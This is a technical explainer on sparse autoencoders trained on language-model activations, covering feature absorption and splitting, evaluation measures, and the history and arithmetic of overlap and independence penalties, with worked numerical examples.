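# Independence and contrastive losses against overlapping latent use in sparse autoencoders

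## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does sparsity on each input leave uncontrolled?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It has a single hidden layer, far wider than its input. It learns to reproduce each activation vector at its output while keeping all but a few of the hidden units at zero. Around 2023, SAEs became a common tool in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Research groups now produce them in large numbers. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite that covers every layer of two models in the Qwen3 family and some layers of a third.

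The usual sparsity requirement limits how many hidden units respond to each input, but not how often the same units respond to different inputs. Several research groups have proposed losses that add a constraint across inputs. Whether such a constraint is worth adding depends on what problems arise without it.

### Why activations need decomposing

For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpreting that vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

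One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A feature here is a property that the model represents, such as "this token starts with S". A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions will not be perpendicular. A feature that is present then adds a small component along other features' directions, which interferes with reading those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that superposition helps only if few features are present at once, since otherwise the interference cancels the gain. If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector is close to a sum of a few directions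 from a long list, and the task is to recover the list from the vectors alone.

An SAE is a comparatively crude method of dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose it over more powerful methods partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the model itself cannot access. They trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

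### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for an activation vector. The encoder turns x into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each hidden unit is a latent. It has one row of the encoder matrix E, which determines when it fires, and one column of the decoder matrix D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The constant vectors b and c are learned along with the matrices. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either silent or active with some positive strength, and the code is the list of these strengths on one input. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) usefully distinguishes a latent, which is part of the SAE, from a feature, which belongs to the model under study. Whether a given latent captures a given feature has to be tested empirically.

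In the basic recipe, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths of all latents, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the weight given to sparsity. The decoder directions need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without increasing sparsity.

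Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) use the TopK rule in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They keep the k largest latents on each input, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. This also avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so one input may use more than k latents and another fewer. JumpReLU, which He and colleagues adopted for the Qwen3 suite, gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents.

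That count is the L0 of the code, and papers usually report its average over inputs. The corresponding quantity for a single latent is its firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. A dead latent never fires, or almost never. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained with countermeasures.

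### Sparse rows, free columns

Per-input sparsity means that few latents are active on each input, while dataset-level sparsity means that each latent is active on few inputs. The table below illustrates the difference with two codes, A and B, for the same four inputs. Rows are inputs, columns are latents, and 1 marks an active latent.

| Input | A: latent 1 | A: latent 2 | A: latent 3 | A: latent 4 | B: latent 1 | B: latent 2 | B: latent 3 | B: latent 4 |
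|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Firing rate | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both codes have two active latents on every input, so both satisfy a TopK limit of k = 2 and have a mean L0 of 2. But in code A two latents fire on every input and the other two are dead, while in code B each latent fires on half of the inputs. L1 and TopK constrain the rows, which are inputs, and have no term for the columns, which are latents. BatchTopK replaces the limit on each row with one limit on the whole table, and still does not constrain individual columns.

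Sparsity on each input does partly constrain the columns. Adding up the table by rows or by columns gives the same total, so mean L0 equals the sum of all firing rates. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 100, which *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses in several experiments, the average firing rate is about 0.15% regardless of training, but any single latent can fire on anywhere from 0 to 100% of inputs. Real SAEs contain both dead latents and dense ones, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as latents active on more than 10% of inputs, or over sixty times the average in this example. Reconstruction error discourages the extreme of code A, because two latents can reproduce only vectors that lie in a plane, but it does not specifically penalize milder forms of the same crowding.

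*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, gives its 16,384 features base firing probabilities from 40% down to 0.05% to imitate realistic data. An SAE that recovered those features exactly would have very uneven columns, because some latents would fire far more often than others.

An older type of sparse autoencoder did have a column constraint. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) gives the standard form, which sums the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a target level and each hidden unit's average activation over the data. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A single target for every unit fits poorly with features whose frequencies differ by a factor of 800. Sparsity by column is also called lifetime sparsity, which *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational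 autoencoders* (2025) reports alongside the share of units above a threshold. Its index is based on the squared mean of a unit's response divided by the mean of its squared response. For a unit that is either on or off, this ratio is the firing rate.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers who compare latents with features they can label repeatedly find two discrepancies. The first is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide up one general feature. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another for those that begin with a capital L. They do not consider this kind of split a serious problem, because both halves are easy to identify and the finer division may sometimes be more useful. Jin and colleagues object that the fragments hide the general concept the model actually uses and take up latents that could have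 captured something else.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent's decoder direction includes the general direction. In the standard example, from an SAE trained on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S does not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's naming of the first letter, which is good evidence that the effect came from that component. Someone using the general latent as a classifier would have had no warning that it missed such cases.

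Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones. In a toy model with known features, they traced absorption to hierarchy. The SAE recovered each feature when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is unlikely to solve the problem.

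### A parent feature and its child

A small example can use the frequencies from that toy model. A parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs. Its child occurs on 5%, always with the parent, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". Both features have strength 1, and their directions, p and c, are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation vector is therefore zero on 75% of inputs, p on 20%, and p + c on 5%. An SAE with two latents can represent these activations in two ways.

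| Input | Share of inputs | Correct code: parent latent | Correct code: child latent | Absorbed code: parent latent | Absorbed code: child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | √2 |
| Firing rate | | 25% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

In the correct code the two decoder directions are p and c. In the absorbed code the child latent has the direction (p + c)/√2, where the division restores unit length, and it must fire at √2 to yield p + c. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) arrives at the same strength for a latent that merges "pet" with "cat". Both codes reconstruct every input without error, so the first term of the loss cannot separate them. The sparsity term can:

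| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Mean L1 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27 |

The code that misrepresents the parent is sparser by either count. Jin and colleagues prove a general version for two latents, in which L1 and TopK both favour absorption over separate representation at equal reconstruction. In the earlier proof by Chanin and colleagues, mean L1 falls further, to 0.25 with these frequencies, because they do not rescale the merged direction to unit length, so the child latent needs a strength of only 1.

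Under TopK, absorption's advantage is lower reconstruction error. With k = 1, the correct code must drop either the parent or the child on the 5% of inputs that contain both, which adds a squared error of 1 on each of those inputs, while the absorbed code drops neither. A real SAE with k = 100 has room for both latents, but absorption still frees one of them to reconstruct another feature, so training still favors absorption.

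L1 and L0 lead to absorption in different ways. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, then on an input with both features the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at √(1 + δ²). Their sum, the L1 norm, falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1, so each small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty. L0 counts the active latents, so it stays at 2 until the parent latent stops firing at δ = 1, where it drops to 1.

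Real features are less regular than this. In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that a looser hierarchy weakens absorption but doesn't eliminate it. When they let the parent's strength vary slightly, absorption became partial. On an input where both features had strength 1, the parent latent still fired, but at 0.22, with the child latent at 1.27. Where the parent's strength was 0.75, the parent latent was silent. When the child instead appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1 on inputs with the parent alone.

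Absorption makes the code sparser over the dataset as well as on each input, so making each latent fire less often may not cure it. In the example, the parent latent fires on 25% of inputs in the correct code and 20% in the absorbed code, while the child latent fires on 5% in both. The KL penalty of the older autoencoders also favors the absorbed code if its target is low. With a target of 5%, and with firing rates standing in for average activations, the penalty on the child latent is zero in both codes, while the penalty on the parent latent is 0.144 in the correct code and 0.094 in the absorbed one. To restore the parent latent's missing activations, a loss that compares inputs has to do something more specific than reduce firing rates.

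### The measures

Since the training loss is lower for the worse of the two codes, a low loss is weak evidence that the features are good. In the extreme case Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible vector, but it would explain nothing. For similar reasons, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight evaluations. Most of the measures that matter for the losses discussed below are in that suite or derive from it. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, audits the general quality measures but leaves out absorption, which it treats as a diagnostic of one specific failure.

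| Measure | What it records | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| KL score | How little the language model's output probabilities shift when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations | higher |
| Automated interpretability score | How accurately a language model, working from a written description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it | higher |
| Absorption rate | Among cases of a feature that a reference classifier detects, the share in which the feature's main latents are silent and another latent carries its direction | lower |
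| Split count | How many latents it takes to detect one feature, counting a further latent only if it raises the detection score by more than 0.03 | lower |
| Composition | The cosine between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other one, averaged over latents | lower |

The KL score and the KL penalty on firing rates both use KL divergence but are otherwise unrelated. The absorption rate and the split count come from Chanin and colleagues, who computed them on a task where the right answer is always known, naming a token's first letter. Their reference classifier is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Their detection score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure and interprets high composition as a sign that several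 latents represent the same information.

In the parent and child example, composition is 0 in the correct code, whose directions are perpendicular, and about 0.71 in the absorbed one. The absorbed code's parent latent misses one in five of the parent's cases, which gives it an F1 of 0.89. Adding the child latent raises F1 to 1, so the split count goes from 1 to 2. The absorption rate stays at zero because it counts only cases that all the split latents miss. If the child made up less than about 6% of the parent's cases, adding its latent would raise F1 by less than the 0.03 threshold, and the same fault would count as absorption.

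## What does it mean to penalise overlap between inputs, and where does the idea come from?

An overlap penalty is a term in an SAE's training loss that grows when different inputs activate the same latents. The intuition is that unrelated inputs, such as a recipe and an HTTP request, share few features, so they should seldom activate the same latents. A latent that activates on both may have several meanings, as polysemantic neurons do.

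### The case for the penalty and its assumption

A latent with several meanings fires whenever any of them applies. Suppose that four unrelated properties each occur on 1% of inputs, never together, and that one latent fires for all four. It fires on 4% of inputs, so both inputs in a random pair activate it 0.16% of the time. In three quarters of those pairs, the two inputs have different properties, and the shared latent is misleading. With four separate latents, only 0.04% of pairs share a latent, and those pairs also share a property. Reconstruction error penalises the merged latent, because one decoder direction cannot reproduce four different ones. A limit on the number of active latents per input does not penalise it, because each of these inputs has one active latent either way.

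Large dictionaries also have enough latents for most pairs of inputs to share few or none. With 65,536 latents, 100 of them active on each input, two inputs would share 0.15 latents on average if activity were spread evenly, so if two unrelated texts share a dozen, there should be an explanation other than chance.

However, the overlap may have a harmless cause. The argument assumes that randomly chosen inputs have little in common, which is only loosely true of language. A feature that occurs on 40% of inputs, like the most common one in *SynthSAEBench*, is present in both inputs of 16% of random pairs, and a good latent for it should fire on both. The arithmetic for the merged latent also works for any four groups of inputs, related or not, so dividing a single concept into four arbitrary parts would reduce overlap just as much.

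Training cannot remove overlap altogether. Codes have no negative entries, so two codes have zero overlap only if they share no active latents. With 100 active latents per input, 65,536 latents can cover at most 655 inputs without sharing, so some inputs in a batch of 4,096 must overlap.

### Three places where a loss can act

Write the codes of a batch as a matrix Z with one row per input and one column per latent. Let z_i be the row for input i, u_a the column for latent a, and d_a the decoder direction of latent a. A loss against overlap or redundancy can compare any of these with others of the same kind:

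| Where the loss acts | Generic formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Between the codes of different inputs | Σ (z_i · z_j)², over i ≠ j | Two inputs using the same latents |
| Between the activations of different latents | Σ (u_a · u_b)², over a ≠ b | Two latents firing on the same inputs |
| Between decoder directions | Σ (d_a · d_b)², over a ≠ b | Two latents adding similar directions |

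Some versions use the dot product itself or its absolute value instead of the square. A batch of three inputs and three latents is enough to show the difference:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss between inputs multiplies entries in the same column. Each pair of inputs shares only latent 1, so all of this loss comes from the first column. It totals 6 because the formula counts each of the three pairs twice. The loss between latents multiplies entries in the same row. Latents 1 and 2 fire together on input 1, and latents 1 and 3 fire together on input 2, so counting each pair twice gives a total of 4. The loss between decoder directions uses none of the nine entries, so it doesn't depend on which latents fire.

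Independence losses usually subtract each latent's average activation before multiplying, so that they penalise correlation rather than joint firing. In this example, latent 1 never varies, so its column becomes all zeros after subtraction and adds nothing to the penalty, even though all of the overlap involves it. The loss then penalises only the pair of latents 2 and 3, which are negatively correlated because they never fire together.

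The second and third losses can favour different codes, as the parent and child features from the first section show. The two latents fire together only in the correct code, so without the subtraction, the loss between latents is lower for the absorbed code. The loss between directions is lower for the correct code, because the latents' directions overlap only in the absorbed one.

### Sparseness and decorrelation in neuroscience

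Neuroscientists were already distinguishing between rows and columns when they asked how selectively neurons respond. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives the index that William Vinje and Jack Gallant introduced:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n)

The n values of r are one neuron's responses to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness, and n neurons' responses to one stimulus for population sparseness. In both cases, 0 means all responses are equal, and values near 1 mean a few responses dominate. In the matrix above, latent 1 has a lifetime sparseness of 0 and the other two latents have 1. The average is 0.67, the same as the average population sparseness over the three inputs, so a latent that fires constantly can be missed if you look only at averages.

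In real codes, even the averages of the two kinds of sparseness can diverge. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* measured both in a model of the visual cortex with 256 units and 1,000 image fragments. It notes that the two correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes and that lifetime sparseness is a poor measure of how a population encodes an image, so improving lifetime sparseness does not guarantee better population sparseness.

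Peter Földiák's 1990 network regulates how often its output units fire, both in pairs and individually. The units inhibit one another, and learning changes the inhibition between units a and b in proportion to y_a y_b − p², where y is 1 for a firing unit and 0 for a silent one, and p is a target firing rate. Inhibition grows until the two units fire together on a share p² of inputs, as two independent units with firing rate p would. This rule is anti-Hebbian, the reverse of Hebb's principle that units which fire together should strengthen their connection. A second rule raises the threshold of any unit that fires more often than p and lowers it for any unit that fires less often.

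Decorrelation removes only linear dependence, so two uncorrelated units may still depend on each other nonlinearly. Independent component analysis (ICA), which Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski cast as a neural network in 1995, aims for full statistical independence. Basic ICA finds no more components than the data have dimensions, but an SAE needs many more latents. In 2011, Quoc Le and colleagues adapted ICA to larger dictionaries by replacing its orthogonality constraint with a softer penalty on reconstruction error, a design quite close to an SAE.

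### Target rates and quotas in early autoencoders

Early sparse autoencoders mostly controlled individual columns, with no term for pairs. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) traces the KL penalty to deep belief networks, an earlier type of layered network. For units treated as either on or off, the penalty is

Σ [ρ log(ρ/r_a) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r_a))], over all units a

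where ρ is the target and r_a the unit's average activation. The penalty is zero at the target and rises on both sides of it, so it pushes nearly dead units up as well as busy units down.

The survey *Representation Learning* (2012) lists alternatives such as penalties on the units' biases and on their outputs, and notes that weights may compensate for a lowered bias. It adds that few papers on sparse autoencoders used L1 at the time, although L1 seemed the natural choice, and that no clear comparison of the variants existed. Later SAEs therefore moved to L1 without a comparison showing that column penalties worked less well.

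*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) explains why so many of these penalties produce sparsity. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and the reconstruction errors, any penalty that increases with a unit's mean activation can lower the unit's average input. With an activation function such as ReLU, a lower input makes the unit inactive more often. The paper also distinguishes a sparse representation from a sparse distributed one, in which few units respond to each example but every unit responds to some examples. A network in which most units are dead is sparse but not distributed. Unlike the KL penalty, a penalty that only pushes activity down has no term to prevent this.

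The winner-take-all autoencoder of Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey (2015) used a quota instead of a penalty. For each hidden unit, it keeps the largest few per cent of activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. TopK applies the same rule to each input, across the hidden units. The quota protects units from dying, but it is the same for every unit. With a quota of 5%, a unit for a feature that occurs on 40% of inputs would miss seven out of eight cases.

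### A plain overlap penalty on images

The loss closest to the intuition at the start of this section comes from work on small image networks. In *Only sparsity based loss function for learning representations*, Bakaraju and Konda (2019) define the One-Vs-Rest loss as the sum of the dot products between the hidden codes of all inputs in a batch. They argue that when data fall into many clusters, an efficient code gives different clusters nearly disjoint sets of active units. If there are many clusters and few units, these sets must be small to avoid overlapping, so penalising overlap leads to sparsity.

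The argument applies only to inputs from different clusters. Bakaraju and Konda acknowledge that the loss would be unusable on a batch from a single cluster, because it would force similar inputs to have different codes. They consider such a batch highly unlikely under random sampling. But a random batch can still contain pairs from the same cluster, and the loss pushes their codes apart too.

They tested the loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after compressing the images with principal component analysis. They trained autoencoders with different weights on the penalty, then trained a simple classifier on the codes. Sparsity and classification accuracy both rose as the weight increased to about 10⁻⁴. Above that, sparsity kept rising but accuracy fell, which suggests that the penalty had begun to remove useful shared structure.

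They also dropped the decoder and trained an encoder of 8,192 units on overlap alone. This requires an extra term to keep average activity up, since otherwise the network could reach zero overlap by switching every unit off. A classifier on the resulting codes reached 57.65% accuracy, compared with 57.79% for a denoising autoencoder (which learns to repair corrupted inputs), 49.46% for k-means clustering and 39.78% for the classifier without any learned code. Low overlap can evidently yield a useful code without reconstruction, but accuracy on ten classes gives little information about whether each unit has a single meaning. The learned weights were mostly local edge-like filters, similar to those of other regularised autoencoders. The encoder did poorly with very small batches, which provide few pairs to compare.

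### Samples and dimensions in self-supervised learning

Research on image models that learn without labels later connected the loss between inputs with the loss between latents. Many of these models train on two distorted views of each image. One part of the loss pulls together the embeddings of the two views, which are the vectors the network outputs for them. Another part prevents the trivial solution of giving every image the same embedding. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods by how they prevent this. Sample-contrastive methods push the embeddings of different images apart. Dimension-contrastive methods, such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, push the correlations between different dimensions of the embedding towards zero.

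Their prototypes for the two families are the first two formulas in the table of losses above. They prove that

Σ (u_a · u_b)² + Σ ‖u_a‖⁴ = Σ (z_i · z_j)² + Σ ‖z_i‖⁴

where the sums of dot products again leave out each vector's product with itself. The proof rests on the fact that the matrices ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same sum of squared entries. Removing the diagonal of each gives the two losses, and the fourth powers restore what was removed. In the three-by-three example, the left side is 4 + 11 and the right side 6 + 9. Garrido and colleagues note a similar lemma in the 2011 work by Le and colleagues, so the link with ICA is more than a loose analogy.

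If every row and every column had length 1, the two losses would differ only by a constant, so minimising one would minimise the other. If only the row lengths are fixed, the loss between inputs equals the loss between latents plus a penalty on long columns, which belong to latents that fire often or strongly.

For image embeddings, the difference seems to matter little. Garrido and colleagues found that the fourth-power sums were less than ten times their theoretical minimum, and that changing which vectors they normalised did not affect the performance of SimCLR, a popular sample-contrastive method. SAEs are a harder case because their columns range from dead latents, which have length zero, to latents that fire on a large share of inputs. Image embeddings can also have negative entries, so dot products between different images can average zero even when individual ones are not zero. In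 an SAE the overlaps cannot cancel, so they average zero only if no two inputs share an active latent.

### Early proposals for language models

No paper appears to have trained an SAE on a language model with a plain overlap penalty, under the name "independence loss" or any other. Early forum proposals dealt with decoder directions, firing rates and replacements for L1.

The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* proposed penalising the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions. As in absorption, an SAE becomes sparser when it merges two features into one latent, perhaps at the expense of a rarer third feature. The merged latent then has a similar direction to the latents for the individual features, which the penalty would discourage. The post also suggested a way to test the assumption that the model's real features are close to perpendicular.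 If they are far from perpendicular, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse.

A commenter ran a quick test of the penalty on a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents for 512 dimensions. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and the average number of active latents rose from about 17 to 18. Both measures worsened only slightly, but the commenter did not check whether the latents had become easier to interpret. Another commenter found that the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, were much less perpendicular to each other than random directions are. This could be a fault of the SAE or a property of the model's features. According to the post, too heavy a penalty could prevent the SAE from discovering features that really are aligned. The penalty is also hard to compute for large dictionaries, since 100,000 latents form about five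 billion pairs.

*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, which also used GPT-2 small, included firing rates directly in the loss. It replaced L1 with a smooth approximation of L0, in which a latent with activation a contributes a/(a + 0.2). An activation of 1 contributes 0.83 and one of 5 contributes 0.96, so strong activations are penalised hardly more than moderate ones. A second term penalised latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. One of the resulting SAEs had 6% fewer active latents per token than a reference SAE with an L1 penalty, about 30% less reconstruction error, and 94 dead latents instead of 3,777.

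This result depended on the minimum firing rate as well as the new sparsity measure. Without the minimum rate, many latents died and the error was much larger. The column term that helped therefore made rare latents fire more, whereas an overlap penalty makes latents fire less. A maximum firing rate and a separate target for each latent also worked to some extent, but neither beat the chosen loss.

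One of the new SAEs had seven latents with firing rates above 20% that the reference SAE lacked. Some responded to a token's position in the text, one to short prepositions such as "on" and "at", and another to tokens soon after a line break. The author inspected them quickly and considered them reasonably interpretable. If so, unrelated texts can legitimately share these latents, and an overlap penalty would act against them most strongly.

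Trials on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, also suggest that L1 can be replaced. SAEs were scored by how many of 180 facts about individual board squares their latents could classify well. The best SAE with a smoothed version of L0 scored 38 and the best with a softened TopK rule scored 45, compared with 29 for L1. The search over settings was informal, so the ranking is tentative. All three methods limit activity on each input separately, so a better score for one of them is not evidence that comparing inputs helps.

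In a list of interpretability projects, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested a more principled approach of working out how feature activations are likely to be distributed and deriving the penalty from that distribution. L1 corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and log(1 + a²) to a Cauchy distribution, which allows more very large values. Both penalties are sums over single latents, which amounts to assuming before training that the latents are independent. Penalising joint firing amounts to assuming that features tend to exclude one another. An overlap penalty goes further by making the expected code of one input depend on which other inputs are in the batch.

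## What does an overlap penalty reward?

For on/off codes, we can calculate exactly what an overlap penalty rewards, and it depends little on whether the inputs are related.

### Plain overlap and firing rates

The following derivation is new here and uses only elementary probability. Draw two inputs independently from the dataset. Let z_a be 1 if latent a fires on the first input and 0 otherwise, and let z′_a be defined the same way for the second.

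1. The overlap is the sum of z_a z′_a over all latents, which counts the latents that fire on both inputs.
2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the latents depend on one another.
3. The two inputs are independent, so latent a fires on both with probability r_a × r_a, where r_a is its firing rate.

The expected overlap is therefore

E[z · z′] = Σ r_a²

Now hold mean L0 at k. With n latents, the average firing rate is k/n, and

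Σ r_a² = k²/n + n × (variance of the firing rates across latents)

The variance is zero only when all latents fire equally often, so the minimum overlap is k²/n. With k = 100 and n = 65,536, this is about 0.15 shared latents per pair. A single latent that fires on 40% of inputs adds 0.16, more than the total for a perfectly balanced dictionary.

So at a given L0, the plain penalty balances firing rates but does not make latents independent, because its formula does not depend on which latents fire together. In the table below, code B is the balanced code from the first section, and code C is a rearrangement of it.

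| Input | B: latent 1 | B: latent 2 | B: latent 3 | B: latent 4 | C: latent 1 | C: latent 2 | C: latent 3 | C: latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every latent fires on half the inputs in both codes, so the expected overlap is 1 in both. But in code C, latents 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and so are latents 3 and 4.

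The same sum of squares appears in work on fast search. Comparing two sparse vectors takes one multiplication for each entry that is non-zero in both, so expected overlap also measures the computation required, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Minimizing FLOPs to Learn Efficient Sparse Representations* (2020) uses this quantity as a regulariser and follows gradient descent on two units that start with activation probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The regulariser lowered the higher probability faster than L1 did. With no other loss, it drove both probabilities to zero.

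If r is the fraction of inputs on which a latent is active, the slope of r² is 2r. One more firing therefore adds five times as much to the penalty for a latent active on 25% of inputs as for one active on 5%. An L0 penalty increases by the same amount for both.

### Squared overlap and joint firing

Squaring the overlap before averaging brings in pairs of latents. The square of Σ z_a z′_a contains a term z_a z_b z′_a z′_b for every pair a and b. If q_ab is the share of inputs on which both latents fire, the expected value of that term is q_ab². A latent always fires together with itself, so q_aa is just r_a, and

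E[(z · z′)²] = Σ r_a² + Σ q_ab², with the second sum over a ≠ b

Squared overlap is therefore plain overlap plus a penalty on joint firing. It is 1.5 for code B and 2 for code C, so it does penalise the copies.

For a batch with code matrix Z, the entries of ZZᵀ are the overlaps between inputs, and the entries of ZᵀZ measure how much pairs of latents fire together. As the previous section noted, the two matrices have the same sum of squared entries, or squared Frobenius norm. That sum is the trace of the matrix times its transpose, and a trace does not change when the factors rotate:

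‖ZZᵀ‖² = tr(ZZᵀZZᵀ) = tr(ZᵀZZᵀZ) = ‖ZᵀZ‖²

Both sides equal 24 for code B and 32 for code C. A penalty on squared overlaps between inputs therefore also penalizes latents that fire together.

Garrido and colleagues warn that this identity doesn't make contrastive and non-contrastive losses interchangeable, because of the fourth-power terms in the row and column lengths. In an on/off code, the squared length of a column is the number of inputs on which the latent fires, so the column term is the sum of squared firing rates multiplied by the square of the batch size. Under TopK the row term is constant, so apart from that constant the two losses differ only by the column term, which is the plain overlap.

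*Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) derives a covariance penalty from the expected squared dot product of two independent images' embeddings. It can drop the extra terms because it assumes that embeddings have unit length and that their dimensions have zero mean and equal variance. SAE codes cannot satisfy the zero-mean assumption, because a nonnegative latent averages zero only if it is dead.

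A squared overlap penalty comes closer to rewarding independence when the SAE fixes the number of active latents. If exactly k of n latents fire on every input, the total amount of joint firing is fixed, and the penalty can only spread it across pairs. At the minimum, every pair fires together on a share k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of inputs. For k = 100, this is 1% less often than two independent latents would. If the SAE can instead reduce the number of active latents, the penalty always rewards less joint firing, down to latents that never fire together. Even with k fixed, getting this close to independence requires all latents to fire equally often, which the features of a language model are unlikely to do.

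### The running example

In the absorbed code of the parent and child example, the child latent fires at √2, so two inputs that both contain the child have a dot product of 2 instead of 1.

| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's contribution to plain overlap | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Child latent's contribution to plain overlap | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 |
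| Plain overlap | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Squared overlap | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Both versions of the penalty are 0.02 lower for the absorbed code. For a parent with frequency P and a child with frequency C, the reduction is 2C(P − C) in either version, which is positive whenever the parent is more common than the child.

Nor is there a barrier on the way to absorption. If the child latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, plain overlap is

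0.065 − 0.025δ + 0.005δ²

which falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. Like L1, the plain penalty rewards every small step towards absorption.

The reward for splitting a latent is larger. Suppose five latents, each firing on 5% of inputs and no two firing together, replace one that fires on 25%. Plain overlap falls from 0.25² = 0.0625 to 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, and squared overlap falls by the same amount. Splitting a latent evenly into m such parts divides its overlap by m. The usual L0 and L1 penalties do not change, since one latent still fires wherever one fired before.

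A sparse autoencoder can also lower an overlap penalty by splitting the parent latent into two copies that have the same direction and fire on the same inputs, each at half the strength. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same, but the parent's contribution to plain overlap halves, from 0.0625 to about 0.031, and its contribution to squared overlap falls to a quarter of its earlier value. A penalty meant to discourage redundancy therefore rewards an exact duplicate. A limit on the number of active latents works against this, because the copy takes a slot another latent could have used. Dividing each code by its length also removes the incentive, because two inputs that contain only the parent feature then have a similarity of 1 with or without the split.

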